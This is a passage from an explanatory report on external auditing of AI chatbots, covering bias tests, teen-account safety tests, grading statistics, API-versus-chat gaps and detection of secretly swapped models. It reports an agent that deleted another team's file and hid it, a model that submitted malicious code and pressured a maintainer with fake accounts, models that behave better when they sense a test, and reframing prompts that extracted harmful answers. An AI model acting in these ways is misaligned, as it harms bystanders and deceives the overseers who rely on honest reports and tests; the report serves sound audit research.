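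Amazon's Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to prompts in standard English. A large share of the errors occurred when prompts left out the verb "to be", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do ("This jacket machine washable?"). With the verb, Rufus answered 6 of 108 product questions wrongly, or 6%. Without it, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering in 25 of 36 cases, or 69%. This finding is more useful than a general bias score because Amazon could act on it without knowing anything else about the audit.

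The program's output still only imitates how people write. The program left many Chicano English prompts unchanged and altered some Appalachian ones so heavily that the researchers had to generate them again. The researchers accept that their results are evidence of bias against text in a dialect, and that showing bias against its speakers would require prompts from them.

Pairing also saves queries. Suppose an auditor sends 200 questions, each in two dialects. Both versions get a good answer in 160 pairs and a bad one in 20. In the other 20 pairs, only the minority dialect fails in 16 and only the standard dialect fails in 4. The overall failure rates are therefore 18% and 12%. If these were two unrelated sets of 200 questions, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, which most researchers would regard as inconclusive. With paired questions, the auditor can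 set aside the 180 pairs with matching results, because they are not evidence that either dialect fails more often. If dialect made no difference, the other 20 should split like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would happen only about 1.2% of the time.

### Accounts that pose as teenagers

Some products treat users differently depending on what the company knows about them, so the auditor needs test accounts as well as prompts. The account's age, country, subscription and past conversations can all affect the answers. An auditor who varies several of these at once cannot tell which one changed the answers.

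In October 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until that year, tested OpenAI's safeguards for teenagers. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the design. Researchers registered four ChatGPT accounts to invented 13-year-olds in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Canada. They linked each account to a parent account and left it unused for at least a day. They then asked the free version of ChatGPT the same 30 questions from each account, starting a new conversation for each question. The questions were split equally among eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm.

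The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful. They pressed ChatGPT for up to 20 more minutes in each of the 71 tests that had begun with a safe answer, often presenting the question as homework, research or fiction. In total, 98 tests (82%) produced at least one harmful answer. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), ChatGPT recommended household items that can be used as poison and wrote a "final goodbye" letter for one of the invented children.

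OpenAI treated the test accounts like any others. It paused the Irish account partway through, as it might have done with a real teenager's, and the researchers counted the unfinished attempts as safe. After publication, OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings but objected that the group doesn't apply its method consistently across AI products.

The test also provides evidence about what triggers alerts to parents, a question that Common Sense Media's work left open. Its Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that parents' accounts received alerts only when the teenager's account contained weeks of sensitive conversations, and suggests that alerts depend on this history. OpenAI said that accounts must first be linked for about three hours. In the October test, the British and Irish parent accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions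 about suicide and self-harm, although the teenagers' accounts had no such history. That fits OpenAI's explanation better. But the American and Canadian parent accounts, which had been linked for just as long, received nothing in at least five days. Four accounts are too few to show whether the country made the difference. The cause could also be human judgement, because an OpenAI employee reviews possible alerts before they go out.

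Common Sense Media ran its full set of prompts on its own test accounts in July and early August, before the teen mode came out, and afterwards ran the same prompts on the same kinds of account. Repeating a test before and after a launch is a good way to measure what changed, but OpenAI had also put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT on 6 August, so some of the difference between the two rounds may come from the model and not from the teen mode.

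### Grading the answers and checking the graders

Someone has to judge which answers are bad, and people disagree about this. The largest audit of how chatbots handle news relied on journalists to grade the answers. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, organised the audit with the BBC. For its report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity about current affairs in 14 languages. The journalists judged whether the answers were accurate, credited the right sources and kept fact apart from opinion.

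The EBU and BBC report that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common was sourcing, which was seriously wrong in 31% of answers. The figure for Gemini was 72%, against less than 25% for each of the other assistants. Major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated facts, appeared in 20% of all answers, according to The Sofia Globe's *Study*. Including minor problems raises the total from 45% to 81%. That gap depends entirely on where the graders draw the line between significant and minor problems, so a headline figure means little without the grading rules.

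The study repeated and extended one the BBC published in February 2025. On questions about the BBC's own news, the share of answers with significant problems dropped from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, according to ASIS International. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

The journalists needed no help from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google or Perplexity to do this, because anyone can question the four assistants. But the graders had a stake in the findings, since they worked for broadcasters whose reporting the assistants were summarising, and the EBU was pressing regulators to enforce laws on digital services and media pluralism. They may have been quicker than other readers to find fault with a missing credit, though they were also better able than most people to notice one.

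One safeguard is to have two people grade the same answers without seeing each other's marks. The percentage on which they agree can flatter them. If each grader fails 10% of answers at random, they will still agree on 82% of them, since both will pass most answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two graders who each fail 10% of answers would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 90%, they score (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is too low for most purposes. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

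Large audits usually have a language model grade the answers, which introduces another kind of error. When failures are rare, even a grader with a low false-alarm rate can flag more good answers than bad ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are bad. A grader that catches 90% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 3% of the good ones will flag 18 bad answers and about 29 good ones. The auditor would then report a failure rate of 4.7% when the true rate is 2%.

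People can remove the false alarms by reading every flagged answer. The American standards agency NIST did this when it searched old test transcripts for cheating by AI models, but it warned that its tool might still have missed some. Missed cases need a separate check. To estimate how many its automated grader missed, the UK AI Security Institute ran the grader on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. It described the results of its study as lower bounds. An auditor can also read a random sample of the answers the grader passed.

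### How many answers are enough

A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a chatbot fails with probability p each time, and an auditor sends n independent queries. The probability of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this probability 5%, and statisticians call it the 95% upper bound:

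(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 queries without a failure, an auditor can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. This limit is about 3 divided by the number of queries, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 queries without a failure. OpenAI claimed more than 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, so a failure that affects 1 user in 100,000 each week would affect more than 10,000 people.

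It would be hard for an outsider to check OpenAI's estimate that 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would break its harassment policy. By the same rule, confirming that the rate was no higher would take about 35,000 queries with no violations, and more if there were even one. The queries would also have to be typical of real conversations, which only OpenAI can sample.

Comparing two groups takes more queries than many people expect. For groups with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each is roughly

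n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if there is one (its "power"). To detect a rise from 10% to 15%, an auditor needs about 680 queries per group. Larger differences need far fewer, and about 190 answers in each round would be enough to detect a drop like the one from 51% to 37% in the BBC's results. An auditor who makes many comparisons also has to set a stricter standard for each, because 20 comparisons at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average. Harvey and colleagues corrected for this when they compared dialects.

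All these formulas assume that the queries are independent, but they rarely are. Chatbots generate their answers partly at random, so auditors often send the same prompt several times to measure how much the answers vary. Harvey and colleagues asked Rufus each question only once because it kept giving the same answer. Most chatbots require repeats, since a product that fails a prompt one time in ten will usually pass a single try. But repeats provide little evidence about prompts that the auditor did not write. In an earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, described by Vilcarino (2025), researchers posing as three 13-year-olds used 20 prompts each and collected 1,200 answers, or 20 per prompt. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.5, those 1,200 answers provided only as much evidence about other questions of the same kind as about 114 independent answers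 would.

The October 2026 result has the same weakness. If its 120 first answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the 41% figure would run from about 33% to 50%. If the four accounts always got the same verdict on the same question, there would in effect be only 30 answers, and the interval would run from about 25% to 58%. The correct interval is probably somewhere between these two. Either way, ChatGPT gave harmful answers to a large share of these questions. But the difference between 41% and the "more than half" of the earlier test means little, because the uncertainty is large and the two tests used different questions.

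### Failures that a tester provokes

The researchers chose subjects on which a bad answer would be dangerous, and pressed hard whenever they got a safe answer. As Brinsa points out, the 41% and 82% figures therefore don't measure the chance that a teenager who uses ChatGPT will get a harmful answer.

Repeated attempts raise the failure rate of almost any product. If each new attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%. The 82% therefore depends on how long the testers kept trying as well as on how good the safeguards are. The figure is still useful, since a determined teenager can keep trying too, but it can be compared only with the failure rate of another product tested just as persistently.

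To estimate how often a chatbot gives harmful answers in ordinary use, an auditor has to know how often users ask the kinds of questions used in the test. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 41% of a certain kind of question. If 1 in 1,000 conversations contains such a question, the harm occurs in about 41 of every 100,000 conversations. If only 1 in 100,000 does, it occurs in fewer than one. The auditor would need the company's usage records to know which rate is closer to the truth.

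Provoked failures are still useful for comparing products. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (since renamed) and CNN used two accounts registered to 13-year-olds to ask ten chatbots about 18 scenarios involving violence, such as school shootings and political assassinations. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, eight of the ten helped plan attacks, and Perplexity and Meta AI did so in almost every exchange. These results show that some companies' products refused requests that others helped with, but not how many teenagers plan attacks with a chatbot.

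### Comparing models that cheat

The same method works on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a good score instead of doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

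Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and repeated each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. At the high end, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%.

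With only 25 scenarios, small differences between models mean little. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches the best Gemini 4 score. The gap between the top models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too wide to be due to sampling error, but a different set of scenarios could easily change the order of models that are next to each other in the table. The ranking also covers only cheating. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

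Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, so for this work it is a third-party auditor in the narrow sense. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia, whose models it tests, on 12 more benchmarks. Its changelog for 2 December includes a "Meta credit" on the cheating benchmark, which suggests that Meta had some part in it. Common Sense Media's institute also has industry ties, since the makers of some of the products it reviews help fund it, though it says it keeps full editorial control.

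Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in developers' training data. This avoids a problem with the *Gender Shades* retest, where the companies could have improved only on a known set of photographs. But an outsider who disagrees with a score cannot rerun the scenarios, and has to rely on Gray Swan's judgement of what counts as cheating.

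## Checking that the tested system is the one people use

An auditor can write fair prompts, grade the answers well and still report on the wrong system. The API may behave differently from the chat interface. The company may have replaced or updated the model. It may also have recognised the auditor's queries and improved the answers, or the model may have detected the test and behaved better than usual. Outsiders can detect some of these problems from the answers alone, but a company that wants to mislead them has several ways to avoid being caught.

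### The API against the chat interface

Most benchmark scores come from APIs, while most people use a website or app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how much results differ between the two by asking seven systems the same questions both ways between March and May 2026. The systems were GPT 5.3 Instant, GPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes.

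The questions came from nine benchmarks. Six test general abilities such as school mathematics and common sense. For these, the researchers used an existing short version that cuts 28,659 questions to 858, because a chat website is slow to query. The other three test social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). The sycophancy test uses posts by people who ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Each post is paired with a version that reverses who was in the wrong, so a model that sides with the writer both times is being sycophantic.

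Each system answered every question five times through each route. The researchers used new accounts, switched off memory and personalisation, and opened a fresh browser for each run. They also turned off web search where they could. Gemini has no such setting, so they asked it not to search. A program waited until every session was ready, then submitted the question to the APIs and the chat interfaces within seconds of each other. Otherwise an update between two runs could have looked like a difference between the routes.

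The seven systems were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate through their APIs than through their chat interfaces, with a standard error of 1.1. Every system did better through the API, and the gap ranged from 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). For comparison, GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 differed by an average of 4.5 points when both ran through the API. The chat interfaces were also less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% for the APIs.

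Some individual gaps between API and chat results are big enough to change an audit's conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on sycophancy in the chat interface than through the API, so an auditor who used only the API would have badly underestimated how much it flatters users. On the bias test, GPT 5.3 Instant scored higher in the chat interface than through the API (93.9% against 91.5%) and GPT 5.4 Thinking scored lower (90.8% against 92.8%), which reversed their ranking.

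Wang and colleagues then tried to make the APIs behave like the chat interfaces. For five of the models, they added hidden instructions that people had published as the companies' own. This made the API answers about as inconsistent as the chat answers but barely changed the accuracy gap, which went from an average of 6.5 points to 6.4, regardless of which interface was more accurate. Changing how randomly the models choose words did not significantly affect accuracy in any of eight trials, and changing how long they reason significantly affected it in only one of eight.

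The companies do not reveal which version of a model produces each chat answer, so part of the gap may come from different models rather than the software around them. This makes the gap harder for an auditor to explain, but it does not affect a measurement of what users get. The study also covered only one subscription plan per company, and benchmark questions are not much like ordinary conversation.

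Companies can use this uncertainty to contest a result. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of all answers about voting logistics and one in three of Claude's were wrong or outdated. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it had obtained comparable results on the web.

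Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, but all three Claude models in the Stanford study by Wang and colleagues did worse on average in the chat interface, so the web version is not necessarily better. The non-profit's web results are the right reply if they cover the same questions at about the same time. An auditor can avoid this dispute by testing the chat interface first.

### Comparing two samples of answers

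Even with the interface they need, auditors can end up querying the wrong model. Many companies run openly published models on their own computers and sell access to them. These companies can save money by secretly substituting another model, such as a smaller one or a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this suspicion into a statistical question. The auditor collects one sample of answers from the API and another from a trusted copy of the model, and asks whether both could have come from the same source. If they did, an answer from one sample should resemble the answers in the other sample as much as it resembles those in its own. The test measures any shortfall with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

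MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are two answers from the API, and E is an average over pairs. The function k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues compute it by counting the positions at which both answers have the same word or character.

Suppose an auditor asks each system ten times to pick a number from 1 to 10. The trusted copy picks 7 eight times and 3 twice. The API picks 7 twice and 3 eight times. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and in each sample 29 of those pairs match, a fraction of 0.644. Of the 100 pairs that take one answer from each sample, 32 match, a fraction of 0.32. The MMD is therefore 0.644 + 0.644 − 2 × 0.32, or about 0.65.

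To find out whether 0.65 is large, the auditor pools all 20 answers, splits them at random into two new groups of ten and recalculates the MMD. If one model produced all the answers, the original grouping was arbitrary and its MMD should be typical of such splits. Of the 184,756 possible splits, 4,252 (2.3%) give an MMD of at least 0.65. The auditor would reject the hypothesis of a single model at the 5% level, but not at the stricter 1% level that Gao and colleagues applied to commercial providers.

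They used 20 to 25 prompts with an average of ten answers to each. In simulations, the test caught a median of 77.4% of quantised and watermarked copies across the cases they tried. In summer 2024 they ran it on 31 commercial endpoints (addresses to which customers send their queries) that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven, including all of Perplexity's, gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, passed every test. Liang is a co-founder of the company, which the paper discloses.

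A provider can fail the test without having swapped the model, because a quantised copy, a watermark or a badly implemented setting can also change the answers. The size of the difference still gives some indication of its importance. One Perplexity endpoint differed from the genuine Llama model about as much as Llama differs from GPT-3.5.

Unofficial resellers are a bigger problem for research. OpenAI does not sell its API in China, for example, so researchers there often use "shadow APIs", services that resell access without saying where they get it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with a method that identifies a model by its characteristic answers to chosen prompts. Eleven failed, and another three differed substantially from the official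 models. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers.

Such identification is probabilistic, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend their findings to the 14 services they did not test. But the resold models' harmfulness scores were sometimes lower than the official models' and sometimes nearly twice as high, so safety results are clearly at risk. A researcher could publish an alarming finding about a model that never produced the answers.

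### What defeats the comparison

The simplest way to defeat the test is to use the substitute for only some queries. In the example above, the genuine model picks seven 80% of the time and the substitute 20%. If the provider sends one query in ten to the substitute, seven will come up 74% of the time. By the formula for comparing two groups in the previous section, the auditor would need about 770 answers from the provider and as many from the genuine model to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Making the difference ten times smaller makes the necessary sample about a hundred times larger.

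*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this with real models. When a fifth of the answers came from a quantised copy, the test of Gao and colleagues flagged the provider about as often as it would have flagged an honest one. Classifiers that can distinguish two model families by their prose with about 98% accuracy did no better than guessing between a model and its quantised copy. Asking the model its name is useless against a provider determined to cheat, because a hidden instruction can tell the model to give a different name. A provider that recognises well-known benchmark questions can also send those to the genuine model and everything else to the cheaper one.

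Honest providers also differ in the temperature they choose (the setting for how randomly a model picks its words), the default instructions they add and the software they run. Cai and colleagues turned the randomness off and sent 100 queries to several providers of the same model, and no provider's output ever exactly matched that of the researchers' own copy. A test strict enough to catch a small swap may therefore also flag honest providers.

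*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried to make the comparison harder to evade. It takes one answer per prompt from the API and ranks it against many from a trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the firm TokenRhythm Technologies, takes the problem of honest variation more seriously. It runs the claimed model on each answer from the API and calculates how surprising the answer is, which is high when the model would have given its words a low probability. It then scores each answer by

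z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An unusual temperature or default instruction shifts the scores of the whole batch, while a substitute model produces a few answers with outlying scores. The method finds the temperature that best centres the batch's scores on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares that count with the highest that honest settings normally produce.

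With 200 queries, costing less than 16 cents, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider swapped 10% of answers, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. In a matched comparison, adapted versions of the rank test and of Gao and colleagues' test caught none of these swaps.

The method still missed every 10% swap and 93% of the 25% swaps when the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model, running on the developer's own platform with default settings. It also requires the claimed model's weights. An auditor can use it to check a company that sells Llama or Qwen, but not to check whether OpenAI is serving the version of GPT it names, because outsiders have no trusted copy of GPT.

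A model that takes over partway through a long conversation can pick up the identity of the model that wrote the earlier replies. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) warns that resellers could exploit this by starting a conversation with the genuine model and switching to a substitute later. Auditors who ask questions only at the start of a conversation would not test the substitute.

### Updates that nobody announced

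An auditor who has no trusted copy of a closed model can compare the API's current outputs with its earlier ones. This shows whether the system changed during or after the audit, but not whether the original model was the right one.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap way to do this. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply, and record the probabilities that the API reports for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers average them over several requests and use a shuffling test like the one above. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method.

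Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. New hardware or software can be detected as a change as well as a new model, so a suspected change does not necessarily mean that a company broke a promise. The cause may matter less to an auditor, because results from before and after a change may describe two different systems.

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return probabilities. Companies can also withdraw them. After researchers showed that they could reconstruct a model's full set of word probabilities through one API setting, several large providers removed or restricted it, according to Cai and colleagues. The changes helped protect trade secrets but also limited what auditors could check. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*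 (2026) describes a method that needs only text and costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives. Its test covered 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

These methods test APIs, and a change to the product's hidden instructions may not affect the API. In 2025, the version of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions on three occasions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the other. An auditor would have had to ask the same questions repeatedly on X itself to notice the changes.

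### Companies that know what the auditor will ask

The best-documented case of a company preparing for its examiners is Meta's response to regulators worried about scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters investigated it using internal documents (Carrier Management, 2025). In 2024 Meta realised that Japanese regulators were judging its efforts by searching its Ad Library, a public database of adverts. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scams there, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the fraudulent adverts they found.

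Within a few months they found fewer than 100 such adverts in a week, and none in the last four days. Internal documents described the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Japan did not impose the advertiser checks that Meta had feared. Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" and compiled lists of keywords that regulators in other countries might search for.

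Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said this was not misleading, because the company removed the adverts from its platforms as well as from the library, and fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams overall. The deleted adverts were gone, but regulators were using their searches as a sample of all adverts, and Meta cleaned the sample more thoroughly than the rest. If it removed every scam that matched 50 popular keywords and no others, regulators searching for those keywords would find none, however many remained. Regulators can guard against this by using searches that the company cannot predict and changing them often.

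An AI company could give an auditor different answers from the ones it gives users. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another. The lender could look fair by changing 15 of the second group's refusals to approvals when the auditor asks, and it could choose borderline applicants so that no single decision looks odd. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) works out the best strategy for this kind of cheating, which is to reach the fairness threshold while changing as few answers as possible. An auditor who has used similar data to estimate the range of answers to expect can catch the cheating if the altered answers fall outside that range. The auditor should keep the range secret, because a company that knew it could alter its answers without leaving it.

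*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who has only the interface the company set up for the audit cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. Such an audit shows that the interface complies, but it may not show whether the product does. A second source of answers, such as decisions that real customers have received, makes detection much more likely. If the auditor can learn the lender's real decisions on a random 20 of the 100 applicants in the second group, there is a 97% chance that those 20 include at least one of the 15 applicants whose answers were altered. In Goyal and colleagues' faked-response experiment, the auditor's second source was the model's internal activations.

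A company may also answer honestly during the audit and change the model afterwards. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) study a company that has to keep the answers it gave the auditor, who could ask again, but can change all the others. How much it can change them depends on the model's capacity, meaning the range of patterns it can fit.

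A model that applies one income threshold has little capacity. If it approves an applicant on £30,000 and rejects one on £29,000, the auditor knows its decision for almost everyone else. A model with enough capacity to fit any data can keep all the answers it gave in the audit and decide every other case differently. Godinot and colleagues prove that no method of choosing questions beats random selection against such a model. In their experiments on common models for tables of data, those with more capacity were also harder to audit robustly.

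The proof covers yes-or-no decisions and a simple measure of fairness, but the problem is likely to be at least as bad for large modern models because they have very high capacity. A random sample still gives a sound estimate of how the system behaved on the day it was tested, but the company can change that behavior afterwards. Godinot and colleagues hope their results will persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access. Auditors who have only black-box access can return later with new questions, using accounts that look like any others.

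### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently under test without any decision by the company. Training data includes large amounts of text about AI testing, and test scenarios often contain signs that they are artificial, such as invented company names or an unrealistically easy chance to misbehave. A model that detects these signs may behave more carefully than it would with a real user.

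An improvement in test results is hard to interpret when a model may have recognised the test. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and used it to submit malicious code to a real software project and create fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario with several models and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so they may be safer, better at spotting tests, or both.

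The replay also tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought nobody real was involved. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate. That counts against the most comforting explanation, that the model would have stopped if it had known the target was real, although the model may not have believed what it was told.

A measured failure rate can be far off if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 80% of an auditor's scenarios and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the rest. The auditor will measure a failure rate of 2%. If real users never make the model suspect a test, it will misbehave in 10% of similar situations with them. To analyse the unrecognised scenarios separately, the auditor would need to know which they are, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When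 a model does mention it, it usually does so in its reasoning, and many chat interfaces hide most of that.

Uninvited auditors have an advantage here, because a question typed into an ordinary account in a customer's words gives fewer clues that it is a test than an elaborate scenario with invented tools and files. This works for testing whether a chatbot gives a teenager a hotline number. Testing AI agents for dangerous behaviour this way is much harder, because a realistic test may do real damage, as the July test could have done.

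### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

Statistical tests can only show that a swap is unlikely, while a cryptographic proof could rule one out for a particular answer. The developer would publish a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, then send each answer with a mathematical proof that a model with that fingerprint produced it. A zero-knowledge proof would do this without revealing the weights, which are trade secrets.

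The obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier. Newer systems can handle language models, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the extra computation as substantial for large ones.

A check that uses fewer resources is possible if the provider shares the random seed, the number that determines which words the model picks when several are likely. Someone with the weights can then repeat the calculation and compare the text almost word for word. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts this kind of check with tests like Gao and colleagues' and the rank test, which show only whether the answers have the right statistical pattern. For a closed model, only someone the company trusts with its weights could do this check.

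Secure hardware is closer to practical use. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter while it runs. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software and weights loaded into it and signs the result. An auditor could record the fingerprint of the model it tested, and users' apps could later check that the same model was answering them. Ghanem and Al-Bander give their top grade only to this kind of evidence.

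Cai and colleagues measured how much the secure version slowed a small Llama model running on one Nvidia chip. With 64 requests at once, the model produced about 3% less text per second, and users waited 16% longer for the first word. With a single request, it produced 15% less text per second. A busy provider could probably accept this slowdown, although a test on one chip is weak evidence about models that run across many.

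The arrangement requires trust in the chip's manufacturer instead of the AI company. It also has to cover everything that shapes the answer. If the hidden instructions or filters run on another machine, a signed statement about the weights won't show that they have changed. A statement sent only to the auditor doesn't help anyone else, because the company could keep one secure machine for audits and serve the public from cheaper ones. Secure hardware also doesn't prevent a model from behaving better when it is being tested.

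Both methods depend on the company. Only it can generate the proofs, since only it has the weights and runs the calculation. Only it can install the secure chips, load the product onto them and let users' apps request the signed statements. It also has to publish enough of its software for outsiders to work out the correct fingerprint. Otherwise, an auditor with a valid signature cannot tell which program the signature covers.

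## Evidence from users, published outputs and satellite images

Some evidence about AI systems is available outside the companies that make them. Users can download their conversations, some chatbots post their answers in public, a browser can record where a website sends data, and satellites can photograph a data centre. Much of this evidence was created before anyone decided to study it, so neither the company nor the model could have improved its behaviour for an auditor. However, outsiders seldom know what share of all use the evidence covers.

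### Conversations that users donate

In data donation, users give researchers their own records of using a service. ChatGPT users can export a file of all their conversations, including which model wrote the answers. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company processes about them, so OpenAI has to offer Europeans something similar.

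Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, used this right to collect 138,231 conversations from 300 people, covering December 2022 to January 2026. They recruited the donors through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and gave them $5 for their conversations. Each donor needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Nearly half lived in the United States, where the GDPR does not normally apply, so the method also relies on OpenAI offering the export more widely than European law requires.

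In conversations donated by ChatGPT users, the share in which the user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50% after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. An auditor sending test prompts could not have discovered this, because finding it required years of records from real users. However, GPT-4o labelled the conversations, and the researchers checked only some of its labels by hand.

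*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) extends the approach beyond OpenAI, using 171,264 conversations from 613 people who requested their data from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek.

If a company offers no convenient way to export conversations, a browser extension can copy them from the page. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) combines a survey of 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, with chats that some of them exported this way. People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, and the donated chats showed the same association. The survey also linked heavier use in general to higher well-being, but the chats did not show this link. Nor could the chats show whether companionship with a chatbot makes people unhappy or unhappy people seek it out. Other extensions change what users see, which lets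 researchers run experiments.

How researchers collect conversations affects what they find in them. ShareGPT, an earlier collection, contains only ChatGPT conversations that people chose to share through an extension. WildChat came from a chatbot whose users knew that others would read their conversations. Karnam and colleagues compared their donors with 300 of WildChat's heaviest users and found that the donors' conversations averaged 6.0 exchanges, against 2.6 on WildChat. People may say less when they know someone is watching, but the two groups may also have used the services for different things.

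### Real answers to real patients

Donated conversations also let researchers grade the answers that people received. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, another site for paid online tasks. These users donated 202,590 conversations, including 15,555 about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, scored ChatGPT's answers for safety from 1 to 7. About one in five conversations counted as high-risk, meaning that their worst answer scored 3 or less.

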